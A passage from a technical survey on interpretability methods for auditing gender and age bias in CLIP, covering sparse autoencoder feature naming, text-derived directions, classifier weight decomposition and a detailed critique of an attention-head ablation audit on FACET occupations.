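3. **Decode:** multiply each active feature by its own learned vector, called its decoder vector, and add up the results to get a reconstruction â of the original.

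A photograph of a smiling woman in a lab coat might become 2.1 times one decoder vector plus 1.4 times another, with nearly all other features at zero. Training needs no labels. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained their autoencoder on CLIP embeddings to minimise

|â − a|² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero. λ sets the balance between them. A common alternative, TopK, keeps only the k largest activations, so every image gets the same number of active features even though some images contain more than others. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with several values of k at once, so that a few features capture the broad content of an image and further ones add detail.

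The features have no names at this stage. Rao and colleagues reasoned that if a feature stands for one concept, its decoder vector should resemble the embedding of a word for that concept. They embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave each feature p the name

name(p) = the word v with the highest cos(p, T(v))

This method needs no language model or human labelling. On several image collections, features with names such as "sunglasses", "striped" and "asleep" responded to matching pictures, and "asleep" did so across different species. However, Rao and colleagues chose these examples from the features whose decoder vectors were closest to their names. Names were less accurate for features with lower similarity to them.

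Training rewards only accurate reconstruction with little feature activity, so a feature need not correspond to a human concept. It could stand for a combination, such as women in hospitals, if that combination occurs often enough in the images. The closest single word might be "nurse", and that label would not show that the feature also depends on gender.

### Directions made from text

With a direction, the researcher works in the reverse order, starting with the words, computing a vector from them and then looking for images or components that match it.

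One way is to average several text embeddings, as Yasser and colleagues did with "Woman", "She" and similar texts. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single wording. But the average still includes everything the texts have in common, such as their reference to a person.

Subtracting one vector from another removes the part they share. Suppose the first entry of a vector stands for "person" and the second for gender, with "man" at (0.8, 0.6) and "woman" at (0.8, −0.6). A head that only detects people outputs (1, 0). Its dot product with "woman" is 0.8, so it might look like a head for women. But "man" minus "woman" is (0, 1.2), and the head's dot product with that difference is zero.

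The difference is also directly relevant to classification. If both text embeddings have length 1, then

E(I)·(T("man") − T("woman"))

is positive when CLIP prefers "man" for image I and negative when it prefers "woman". Gandelsman and colleagues used a direction of this kind to find the neurons behind the choice between "dog" and "deer".

Subtraction treats a trait as a scale with two ends. This is a simplification for gender and a worse one for race. FairFace, for example, has seven racial groups and no obvious pair to subtract. An auditor can instead compare each group with the average of the others, but the result then depends on which groups are included.

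The difference between two words' embeddings can also reflect more than their meanings, such as their spelling. Goh and colleagues fed pictures of words into CLIP's image encoder and found that "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gave "Queen", but this kind of arithmetic worked only in some cases, and only after they masked neurons that respond to spelling. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the two encoders suggests that a direction computed from text may miss part of what the image encoder uses.

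### The choice of words and images

All the automatic labels depend on the list of candidate texts. If "a photo of a woman" weren't on the list for the made-up head, TextSpan would choose "a photo of a nurse" first. The head would be the same, but a reader would take it for an occupation head.

The label given to a real component can also depend on the list of candidate texts. For the neuron whose top words included "yacht" and "cabriolet", Gandelsman and colleagues also tried a list of about 28,000 image descriptions. The top four descriptions mentioned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a caricature of a celebrity and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. A reader would think of vehicles after seeing the top words but might think of wealth after seeing these descriptions.

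TextSpan's list of sentences reflects what the researchers had already noticed. According to the appendix of *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, they asked ChatGPT for general descriptions of images, then for more examples of patterns they noticed in the first results, such as colours and letters. The list therefore gives colour heads more chances to get a clear description than heads for traits that few of the sentences mention. This is one reason a later audit added demographic terms to the list.

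The label also depends on the images. If the made-up head had processed only the two photographs of women, its first entry would be the same for both, so the variance of "a photo of a woman" would be zero and TextSpan would label the head "a photo taken indoors". A head that separates men from women can get a gender label only if the image set includes enough of both. ImageNet, a standard source of images for this work, wasn't designed to represent people evenly.

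For sparse features, the choice of images matters earlier, when the autoencoder is trained. Both Rao and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues trained theirs on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. An autoencoder is less likely to learn a feature for a group of people who rarely appear in its training images.

### Comparing image vectors with text vectors

Labelling assumes that a vector from the image encoder means the same as a text vector pointing the same way. CLIP's training only partly ensures this, because an image and its caption can be each other's best match and still have quite different vectors.

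When researchers train a sparse autoencoder on both image and text embeddings, many features respond only to images or only to text. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) call this a split dictionary in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*. In the extreme case, a picture of a nurse and the caption "a nurse" have no active features in common, even though their embeddings are similar.

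They proved that whenever a split dictionary exists for a set of matching pairs, there is another dictionary in which every pair shares a feature. The proof allows one extra decoder vector per pair, so it doesn't show that a compact dictionary of this kind exists. In practice, they trained on pairs and added a penalty

Σ √(z_i² + w_i²)

where z and w are the activations for the image and its caption. If both activate the same feature at strength 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. If they activate different features, it is 2. Together with a method that randomly masks features during training, this produced more features that respond to both images and text. An audit that names features by the nearest word has more reason to trust the names if the same features also respond to text.

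### When the closest word is a poor match

Even the closest word in a good list may be a poor match for a feature. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the naming method gives every feature a word regardless. If the 6,144 decoder vectors of their smallest ViT-L/14 autoencoder pointed in random directions, the best match for any given word would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.13.

They therefore accepted a name only if its similarity exceeded 0.42 and was at least twice that of the second-best word, and they allowed only one word per feature. In the autoencoder they used for their analyses, 140 of the 6,144 features received a name, including "smile", with a similarity of 0.59. Autoencoders with two and four times as many features yielded 132 and 121 names.

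The other features may still be meaningful. The word list came from web captions and contained "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good feature for blue could fail because its second-best word was almost as close as the best. A feature for a concept that takes a phrase to describe would also fail.

The 0.42 threshold also depends on leaving a learned offset in the word embeddings. A sparse autoencoder subtracts this offset from each embedding before encoding it. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted it from the word embeddings too, the best similarities clustered around 0.1 and peaked between 0.15 and 0.2, not far above the level for random vectors. When they left it in, good matches scored above 0.42. More than 95% of the words kept the same best-matching feature either way, and manual checks suggested that the lower scores understated how good the matches were.

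Goh and colleagues saw a similar shift with pictures of words. "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, mainly because both pictures showed black text on a white background. After they subtracted the average over 10,000 words, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, which was still the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". A similarity score is therefore informative only when compared with others calculated the same way.

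## Comparing labelled features with a classifier's decisions

A text label describes what a component's output resembles, but a bias audit also has to connect the component to the model's answers. One way to do this is to run a classifier on many photographs and check whether a labelled feature is stronger when the classifier gives one answer than when it gives the other.

Most studies of this kind train a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings instead of using captions. The classifier is usually linear, which means it scores an image by taking the dot product of the image's embedding with a learned weight vector, θ. High scores indicate one class and low scores the other.

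### Named features and gender predictions

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs to predict whether the person was a woman. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was about 0.99. They then used their hierarchical sparse autoencoder to compare how strong six named features were in photographs the classifier labelled male and in those it labelled female. The features were "bearded", "blondes", "black", "hair", "glasses" and "ginger".

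Three of the features differed in strength by predicted gender. "Bearded" was stronger with male predictions, "blondes" was stronger with female ones, and "glasses" was modestly stronger with male ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues call these associations significant, but they present them as density plots and boxplots, without stating effect sizes or naming a statistical test. They also found that the CelebA photographs that most strongly activated each of the three features matched its name.

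Because the classifier is so accurate, these associations reveal little about how it works. Suppose a classifier ignores hair completely and labels 100 women and 100 men correctly. If the "blondes" feature is strong in 40 of the women and 5 of the men, the classifier labels 40 of the 45 photographs with a strong feature (89%) as female, compared with 60 of the other 155 (39%). This association arises entirely because the feature is strong in more of the photographs of women. A more informative test would check separately for women and men whether the classifier's score rises or falls with the feature's strength.

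Zaigrajew and colleagues also raised the strength of individual features, converted the result back into a CLIP embedding and ran the classifier again. Raising "bearded" moved the prediction towards male, raising "glasses" did so more moderately, and raising "blondes" moved it towards female. The probabilities levelled off as the features grew, and the researchers suggest that these plateaus help to measure the strength of each association. But a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so even a weak association will produce a plateau if the feature grows enough.

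They showed this experiment for one photograph of a woman and one of a man. The small sample matters less with a linear classifier, because raising a feature by a fixed amount changes the score by the same amount in every photograph, as long as nothing rescales the embedding afterwards.

It is harder to know what else the "bearded" feature contains. Suppose the first entry of an embedding represents a beard and the second represents all other signs of a male face. Nearly every bearded person in the autoencoder's training images is a man, so the feature's decoder vector might be (0.8, 0.6). A classifier with weights (0, 1) gives the beard entry no weight, but raising the feature by 2 adds (1.6, 1.2) to the embedding, which raises the male score by 1.2.

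Large increases can also produce embeddings unlike those of any real photograph. In an image search experiment in the same paper, the researchers raised a "germany" feature to 20 and then 30, although this autoencoder's features exceeded 15 only 21 times in ImageNet's validation images.

Removing a concept avoids such extreme values. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes a method for rewriting a CLIP embedding as a weighted combination of a few words. On CelebA, deleting the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" lowered a linear classifier's score for detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.59, but lowered a gender classifier's score only from 0.89 to 0.85. The small drop in the gender score fits the modest association that Zaigrajew and colleagues found, although the deleted words may have carried other information.

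### Splitting a classifier's weights into named features

A linear classifier makes it possible to calculate what each feature contributes. With zᵢ for a feature's strength and wᵢ for its decoder vector, the autoencoder's reconstruction of an embedding x is z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₚwₚ. Taking the dot product with the classifier's weights gives

θ·x ≈ z₁(w₁·θ) + z₂(w₂·θ) + … + zₚ(wₚ·θ)

A feature's contribution to the classifier's score is its strength in the photograph multiplied by its alignment with the classifier's weights. The alignment is the same for every photograph. A feature with a strength of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.4 adds 0.2 to the score.

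Kaushik and colleagues used this to examine a classifier that they had trained to detect blonde hair in CelebA photographs from CLIP ViT-B/16 embeddings. Their candidate names were 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions. These are the names of the seven features most aligned with "blonde" in a standard autoencoder and in their own version, which they trained to use the same features for images and text:

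| Rank | Standard autoencoder | Group-sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "beautiful blonde" | "beautiful blonde" |
| 2 | "golden retriever" | "blond girl" |
| 3 | "cactus" | "golden retriever" |
| 4 | "polar bear" | "britney spears" |
| 5 | "bleach" | "blonde woman" |
| 6 | "heron" | "beautiful blonde" |
| 7 | "Australian shepherd" | "young blonde" |

"Beautiful blonde" appears twice in the last column because two features can have the same closest phrase. The classifier and the photographs were the same in both cases, so an auditor with only the standard autoencoder would have seen no sign of gender beyond the first name.

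Kaushik and colleagues take "girl" and "woman" as a hint that the classifier relies on gender, which fits the known link between gender and blond hair in CelebA. The names alone are weak evidence, because a feature that responds to blond hair on anyone might still be named "blond girl" if "blond man" is too rare in web captions to be on the list. Comparing the feature's strength in photographs of blond men and blond women would show whether it depends on gender, but the case study reports only the names.

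The ranking also leaves out how strongly each feature activates. The "golden retriever" feature may respond to golden fur and so align well with the classifier's weights. But if it is almost never active in portraits of celebrities, it contributes almost nothing to the classifier's decisions about those portraits.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, tested how much this omission matters when CLIP classifies images from captions. On ImageNet, they switched off sparse features in order of supposed importance and tracked how quickly the model's score fell. They gave each ordering a number, which is lower when the score falls faster. Ranking features by alignment alone gave 20.0, measures that combined alignment with strength gave 16.6 to 17.7, and a random order gave more than 25. Alignment alone is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to which features matter.

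*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied gender bias in hair colour classification on CelebA, using CLIP ViT-B/16 and an autoencoder with 16,384 features. Choosing features by their CLIP similarity to text failed to pinpoint the relevant ones, so an auditor who looks only at features with names like "woman" could miss those that matter most to the classifier.

### A sex bias that the words missed

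Some methods skip the autoencoder and compare a classifier's weights with word embeddings. *CUBIC* (2025), for example, uses the embedding of a concept's description to estimate how the concept affects a linear classifier. Like text labelling, this relies on the image and text encoders representing a concept in the same way.

Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, tested such a method on biases that they had created themselves. They trained linear classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from chest X-rays. They used embeddings from CLIP and from UniMedCLIP, a medical model of the same type. They then approximated each classifier's weights as a weighted sum of word embeddings:

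θ ≈ c₁T("globular") + c₂T("narrow") + … + cₖT("male")

A positive coefficient c means that the word points towards the disease.

In the first experiment, the X-rays of one class were blurred or brightened. Both models' coefficients changed when the X-rays were brightened. With blurred images, CLIP gave more weight to "blurred", but UniMedCLIP hardly did.

In the second experiment, they made men more common among the patients with the disease and less common among the healthy ones, in steps of 5%, 15% and 25%. The coefficient for "male" should have risen and the one for "female" fallen, but both hardly changed, and "female" had the higher coefficient throughout.

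To find out why, Bertolini and colleagues retrieved the X-rays that the method ranked as most typical of "male" and "female". These matched the patients' actual sex not much more often than guesses would. Both models also tended to place X-rays closer to "male" than to "female". They conclude that the images and the words probably represent sex differently. However, their checks all used words, so they don't show whether the classifiers had learned the bias.

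In an audit, the absence of "woman" from a list of words is weak evidence that a classifier ignores gender. This may be less of a problem for ordinary portraits, because CLIP is much better at matching them with gendered words.

### Several partial stand-ins for gender

A classifier may also depend on gender without having any single feature for it. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in another CelebA classifier for blond hair. They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that, unlike CLIP, has no text encoder, on photographs in which hair colour and gender were strongly correlated.

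Their method looks for concepts that could explain the classifier's mistakes:

1. Cut patches from the photographs that the classifier assigns to a class, and break down the network's activations on them into ten concepts.
2. For each mistake, calculate how the activations would have to change to move the classifier towards the right answer.
3. Check which concepts this correction switches on or off.

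A concept gets a high score if the correction tends to switch it on for blond people the classifier missed and off for people wrongly labelled blond. The reasoning is that the missed people already have blond hair, so whatever the correction adds is more likely to be a shortcut.

The method flagged about three concepts per model on average, and none of them matched gender well. Vitry and colleagues measured the correlation between each concept's presence and the gender labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average was 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for the others, and no concept exceeded 0.4. An image-labelling model described the main concept for blond hair with terms such as "human hair" and "hair wig". The researchers judged from the patches that the concept captured the hair's shape and length more than its colour.

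Removing the flagged concepts together nevertheless raised accuracy for the worst-affected combination of hair colour and gender from 43.4% to 53.8%. Overall accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.9%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that hair length, eyeshadow and lips each carry some information about gender, so removing several helps even though none is a gender feature.

The improvement could be due to chance, since removing the same number of random concepts gave an average of 45.4%, with an uncertainty of 17.9 points. The test set also contains only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst-affected group, the gain amounts to about 19 more of them classified correctly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts and found that having too few examples from small groups made choosing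 between models or tuning their settings unreliable.

The method may also partly explain the lack of a gender concept. Vitry and colleagues built the concepts from small patches, while the signs of gender are spread across a whole face. They reused the patch size from Waterbirds, where the misleading background fits easily into a patch. The CLIP studies break down an embedding of the whole image, so they could find a single gender feature where this method can't. The two kinds of result are therefore compatible.

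### What a "bearded" feature could mean

Even if a gender classifier uses the "bearded" feature, the feature isn't necessarily a bias. At least three explanations for its use are possible, and they have different consequences.

A beard feature may be a legitimate cue for gender in CelebA, because the dataset's labels record perceived gender and a beard is good evidence of that. The same feature would be much harder to justify in an occupation classifier.

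The feature may instead represent other signs of a male face, as in the example with the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6). Removing the feature would then change the predictions, but removing beards from the photographs would hardly affect them. An auditor could check this with pairs of photographs of the same man with and without a beard.

Or the association may be a by-product of CelebA's composition, since celebrities' hair and grooming may differ from other people's. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) found that blond people in this dataset are more than 1.5 times as likely as others to have wavy hair. It also found that more than 8% of non-blond people are bald or wear a hat, compared with hardly any blond people. Blond hair also seems to be longer, although CelebA has no label for length. A feature that separates blond from non-blond people could therefore be responding to any of these differences.

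Whether a feature counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. A gender classifier can use blonde hair as a stand-in for being a woman, and a hair colour classifier can do the reverse. *ConceptScope* (2025), a tool for auditing image datasets with sparse autoencoders, sorts features into "target", "context" and "bias", so a "blondes" feature would need a different category in each task.

Zaigrajew and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues both examined classifiers trained on CelebA, which could have learned the link between gender and hair from that dataset rather than from CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings were more vulnerable to such misleading correlations than classification with captions. To test whether the association is present in CLIP itself, an auditor would have to replace the trained weights θ with a difference between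 caption embeddings, such as T("a photo of a blond person") − T("a photo of a dark-haired person"), and repeat the analysis.

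## One audit in full, gender and age heads in a large CLIP model

Yasser and colleagues tested CLIP directly, without training a classifier on its embeddings. They used words to pick out attention heads that might carry gender or age bias, ablated those heads, and measured how the model's choices among 42 occupations changed. They call the work a feasibility study, and they use ablation to locate bias but do not propose it as a remedy.

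The audit examines an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-text pairs. It focuses on the 64 heads in the last four layers, out of 384 in the whole model.

The photographs came from FACET. Yasser and colleagues removed ten of its 52 classes, including "student", "patient" and "speaker", which they call prediction sinks. The model correctly labelled 64.30% of the remaining 25,416 images. Removing these classes may have hidden some bias, since five of the ten were among the twenty classes with the largest gender gaps when Gustafson and colleagues tested a smaller CLIP model.

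### From words to a shortlist of heads

The method starts with five texts for each demographic group:

| Group | Texts |
|---|---|
| Male | Male person, Man, Masculine face, Male individual, He |
| Female | Female person, Woman, Feminine face, Female individual, She |
| Non-binary | Non-binary person, Androgynous face, Gender-neutral person, They, Non-binary individual |
| Young | Young person, Youth, Young adult, Youthful face, Teenager |
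| Middle | Middle-aged person, Adult, Mature adult, Middle-aged face, Grown-up |
| Older | Older person, Elderly, Senior, Aged face, Elder |

Each occupation also has five texts. Those for "doctor" include "Physician" and "MD", and those for "nurse" include "Caregiver" and "Registered nurse". The researchers then ranked the heads as follows:

1. Embed the five texts, scale each embedding to length 1 and average them. The result is the prototype of that group or occupation.
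2. For each head and each occupation, average the head's output over all photographs of people in that occupation.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between this average and the occupation's prototype, and between the average and each demographic prototype.
4. Put the head on the shortlist if it passes two thresholds for at least one occupation.

One threshold applies to the gap between the two demographic prototypes that the average output matches best. If s₁ and s₂ are the largest and second-largest similarities, ignoring their signs, the head must satisfy

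|s₁| − |s₂| > τ_gap

This excludes heads that match every group about equally, such as one that only detects people. The other threshold, τ_occ, is the minimum similarity to the occupation's prototype, again ignoring sign. It excludes heads that are almost unrelated to the occupation.

Suppose that for photographs of nurses, a head's average output has a similarity of 0.12 with "female", 0.07 with "non-binary", 0.03 with "male" and 0.09 with "nurse". The gap between the two highest gender similarities is 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05. The head makes the shortlist if τ_gap is 0.04 and τ_occ is 0.06, but not if τ_gap is raised to 0.06.

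The non-binary prototype affects the gap in this example even if the photographs show no non-binary people. Without it, the second-best match would be "male" and the gap would be 0.09. Also, neither threshold requires the head to match a demographic group better than it matches the occupation.

A bigger weakness is that step 2 averages men and women together. For example, a head might output (3, 1) for every man and (−3, 1) for every woman, where the first entry represents gender and the second represents something common to all the photographs. FACET's doctors are almost evenly split in this test, with 180 men and 179 women, so the head's average output for doctors would be about (0.01, 1). That average's similarity with the gender direction would be close to zero, although the head separates men from women perfectly. In an occupation that is 80% men, the average would be (1.8, 1) and the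 similarity 0.87. Such a head could still reach the shortlist through an unbalanced occupation, but its score would depend on the proportion of men and women in the photographs.

The opposite error is also possible, because a head that adds the same female-leaning vector to every photograph would score highly even though it treats everyone alike.

TextSpan is a useful check on this because it considers only how a head's output varies between images. Yasser and colleagues added 48 terms, one for each of the 42 occupations and six demographic groups, to its 3,497 general descriptions and listed the top 20 texts for each head. A gender term on that list explains more of the head's variation than each of thousands of descriptions of colours, places and objects.

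Finally, they mean-ablated the shortlisted heads, using averages over all the FACET images.

### Gender and age gaps before ablation

For each occupation, Yasser and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depended on gender or age. They ran 42 tests and corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, here to 5%. Predictions differed significantly by gender for 19 occupations and by age for 7.

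These were the five occupations with the strongest dependence on gender:

| True occupation | V | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | A common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.450 | 44.9% | 83.1% | "doctor": 20.1% of men, 3.1% of women |
| Doctor | 0.399 | 37.2% | 13.4% | "nurse": 39.4% of men, 78.2% of women |
| Labourer | 0.298 | 44.7% | 29.8% | "farmer": 9.6% of men, 22.1% of women |
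| Craftsman | 0.279 | 41.5% | 31.6% | "seller": 14.2% of men, 38.6% of women |
| Ballplayer | 0.255 | 82.4% | 33.3% | "tennis player": 3.4% of men, 30.0% of women |

The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses. It also labelled male doctors as nurses slightly more often than as doctors, so gender worsens a confusion that exists for both men and women.

Some of this confusion may come from the photographs. Gustafson and colleagues note that a person in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and they let annotators record a second class in such cases. If the annotators were quicker to call a woman in scrubs a nurse, FACET's labels contain some of the same bias. The class names could matter too. "Craftsman" contains "man", so a neutral word might remove part of that gap.

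The size of a gap also depends on the set-up. The gap here is 38.2 percentage points, whereas Gustafson and colleagues found that a ViT-B/32 model choosing among all 52 classes recognised female nurses 12.9 points more often than male ones.

The audit provides almost no evidence about non-binary people. Only 55 of the images show people whom annotators placed outside the gender binary, and no occupation has more than ten such images. A significance test required at least 20, so Yasser and colleagues left non-binary people out of all these tests, although they used the non-binary prototype to choose heads.

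### Removing four heads

The gender shortlist contained four heads: L21H2 (layer 21, head 2), L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. Ablating all four lowered the overall V for gender from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%, or about 107 more images classified correctly.

The control used ten random sets of four heads from the same layers. V stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and accuracy fell slightly to 64.16%.

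It is unclear what the overall V of 0.381 measures. When choosing thresholds, the researchers averaged V over the occupations with significant differences, but given the five highest values in the table, the average over 19 occupations can't be more than 0.28. The overall figure may instead come from pooling all the photographs. In that case even a perfect classifier would have a V well above zero, because the men and women in FACET tend to have different occupations, so a fall of 5% is hard to interpret. The results for single occupations don't have this problem, since everyone in each test has the same true occupation.

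For doctors, the effect was much larger:

| Heads ablated | V | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "doctor" | Men labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 14.0% | 74.3% | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 37.8% | 38.9% |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 13.4% | 78.8% | 36.7% | 39.4% |
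| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

Ablating L23H4 alone doubled the share of female doctors whom the model labelled correctly. It also lowered V by 0.162, which is 87% of the 0.187 reduction from ablating all four heads together. The other three heads' effects overlap with that of L23H4, so their contribution can't be read as the remaining 13%. The four individual reductions add up to 0.246, which is more than the joint reduction.

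With all four heads ablated, the model labelled about 41 fewer women as nurses and about 29 more as doctors. Most of the change was therefore towards the correct label, although about a dozen women got a different wrong label. The gender gap in accuracy for doctors shrank from 23.8 to 8.7 percentage points.

The change that raised accuracy for doctors also lowered it by 5.4 points for nurses. Across the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, accuracy rose in 11, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. The average rose from 58.1% to 58.7%.

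The images used for mean ablation probably contribute to this trade-off. Because FACET shows more men than women, replacing a gender head's output with its average changes little for men but pushes every woman's embedding towards "male". This would make "nurse" less likely for both female doctors and female nurses, and it fits the table, where the figures for men hardly change. An average that weights men and women equally would still remove the head's contribution to the gap, but it might do less harm to the classification of nurses.

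The gains and losses were more even for craftsmen. Ablating all four heads raised the share of women labelled correctly from 31.6% to 41.1% and lowered the share of men from 41.5% to 38.6%. The test included 598 men and 158 women, so about 15 more women and 17 fewer men were labelled correctly. V fell from 0.279 to 0.220, and L23H4 again accounted for most of the reduction.

### What head L23H4 responds to

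In the audit's version of TextSpan, the texts for L23H4 include "A photo of a woman" and the added term for male gender. Other studies of the same model describe the head more broadly. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), which examines how consistent each head's labels are, classifies it as "People".

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) described L23H4 without using its responses to images. They took the matrix that determines what information the head passes on and split it into 64 pairs of directions. In each pair, one direction represents what the head reads from the image patches and the other represents what it writes to the running total. They then described each direction with a few phrases from a large dictionary of concepts. The phrases for the five strongest pairs concern men, women, boys, children, spouses, and pairs and groups of people.

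Ablating the whole head therefore removes information about age, family relationships and the number of people along with gender. Any of these could affect how the model labels an occupation. Gentile and colleagues suggest removing single directions instead. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing whole heads that TextSpan had linked to the background raised it to 68.0%. Removing only the gender directions in L23H4 could show whether they are enough to explain the change for doctors.

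The other three heads show that a head's label poorly predicts the size of its effect. L21H2 has one of the most obvious gender labels in the original TextSpan results, but ablating it lowered V for doctors only about a quarter as much as ablating L23H4 did.

L22H14 seems to be a false alarm. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* lists "A silver color" as the head's first text, followed by "Play of light and shadow" and "Image with a white color". Ablating the head slightly increased V for doctors and lowered it by only 0.004 for craftsmen. The head may have reached the shortlist because of something it adds to every photograph, which mean ablation leaves in place.

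Yasser and colleagues conclude that gender information passes through a narrow bottleneck just before the model's output. Their ablation may overstate the evidence for this because it removes only a head's direct effect on the output. When L21H2 is ablated, any gender information it passes to L23H4 remains. The test captures nearly the whole effect of a head in the last layer, which has almost no later components to influence. Rerunning the model with L21H2's output replaced inside the network would show how much L23H4 depends on it.

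The result also comes from a single model. *Pruning the Paradox* labels L23H4 "Objects" in OpenAI's own ViT-L/14. But Gentile and colleagues found a head with a similar range of phrases about people in the larger ViT-H/14, so that model would be an obvious place to repeat the experiment.

### Choosing thresholds by the score they report

The most serious objection to the audit is that Yasser and colleagues chose its two thresholds on the same images they used to report the results. They tried 40 values of τ_gap and 60 of τ_occ, and for each of the 2,400 combinations they ablated all the heads that passed, then calculated V and accuracy. They kept the combination with the lowest V among those that didn't reduce accuracy.

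A search like this tends to find a reduction even if the method for ranking heads is worthless. If the heads in each combination were chosen at random, some combinations would still lower V by luck, and the researchers would report the one that lowered it most. The lack of an accuracy loss is also not an independent finding, because they had already rejected every combination that caused one. The random heads did not benefit from a similar search, because the researchers averaged ten draws instead of choosing the best.

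The researchers acknowledge the risk of circularity and give three replies. The first is that the search is over thresholds, not individual heads. The similarities that decide which heads pass are computed from text and image embeddings, not from the ablation results. This does limit the search, which can't select an arbitrary set of four heads. But different thresholds produce different shortlists, and the researchers chose between them using the same score they later reported.

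They also cite the random control, arguing that if the chosen heads were arbitrary, random heads from the same layers would lower V by a similar amount. The control does show that removing four random heads from these layers isn't generally enough to match the result. Luck alone is also unlikely to explain it. If the effects of random sets followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 sets would lower V by about 0.007, well short of the actual 0.019.

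However, the effects probably don't follow a bell curve, because one head, L23H4, has a far larger effect than most. Ablating the three heads on the age shortlist, which also includes L23H4, lowered the gender V by 0.015, and Yasser and colleagues attribute most of that to L23H4. A random set has a one-in-16 chance of including this head. Probably none of the ten sets included it, because their results would have varied more if even one had. Anyone searching through random sets would soon have found one that included L23H4 and gave a reduction nearly as large as the reported one.

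The control is therefore good evidence that L23H4 affects the model's gender bias, but weak evidence that text is needed to find it. Ablating each of the 64 late heads in turn would probably have found the same head without any text, and would take far fewer tests than the 2,400 combinations.

Their remaining reply is that the TextSpan labels and the shift in predictions towards the correct occupation both agree with the shortlist, and neither was used in the search. For L23H4, the labels are the stronger evidence because TextSpan never uses the ablation results. They don't support choosing L22H14, whose general labels concern colour and light.

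The change in predictions is only partly independent evidence, because the search favoured a lower V and we would therefore expect some narrowing of the gap between male and female doctors. But V would also have fallen if the predictions for women had moved from "nurse" to a random mixture of other jobs. Most moved to "doctor", which is additional evidence, although the accuracy condition somewhat favoured correct answers.

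None of the replies replaces a test on new images. The researchers could have chosen the thresholds on half of the photographs and reported V on the other half. To test the ranking, they could also have shuffled the similarity scores among the heads, repeated the whole search, and compared the best result with the real one.

### Why the age result is weaker

The age shortlist had three heads, L21H5, L22H4 and L23H4. Ablating them lowered the overall V for age from 0.224 to 0.222 and raised accuracy to 64.50%. Ablating random heads from the same layers gave an average V of 0.226, so the shortlisted heads did only slightly better. The search favoured a reduction in V for age just as it did for gender, so it can't explain this lack of effect.

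The largest age gap was among security guards. The model labelled 89.3% of young guards correctly, 69.1% of middle-aged ones and 44.8% of older ones. Ablating all three heads left the figure for older guards unchanged and raised V for guards from 0.238 to 0.247. Ablating L23H4 alone raised V to 0.252, although the same ablation reduces gender bias among doctors.

There were only 29 older guards, so 44.8% is 13 people, and one changed prediction moves the figure by 3.4 points. The gap between young and older guards is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the older group is too small to detect a modest improvement.

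Yasser and colleagues suggest that the model spreads age information over many heads but concentrates gender information in a few. They also allow that their way of ranking heads may work less well for age, and there are several reasons to take this second explanation seriously.

The texts for the age groups don't match FACET's categories well. Gustafson and colleagues defined "younger" as a perceived age under 25, "middle" as 25 to 65 and "older" as over 65. Someone who looks 28 belongs to the middle group, but "Young adult" describes them better than "Middle-aged person" or "Mature adult". A head that responds strongly to youth could therefore match the "young" prototype on many photographs labelled "middle" in FACET.

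The gap threshold may also be harder for age heads to meet. Ages form a scale, so a head that responds to older people may match the "middle" prototype almost as well as the "older" one. The gap between its two best matches would then be small, and the head would fail even if it strongly affected the model's answers.

The age differences also vary in direction. The model recognised young guards and nurses more often than older ones, but did better with older sellers, ballplayers and boatmen. It labelled 28.6% of older nurses as doctors, compared with 4.3% of young ones. Removing a single age signal could therefore narrow the gap in some occupations and widen it in others, leaving the overall V almost unchanged.

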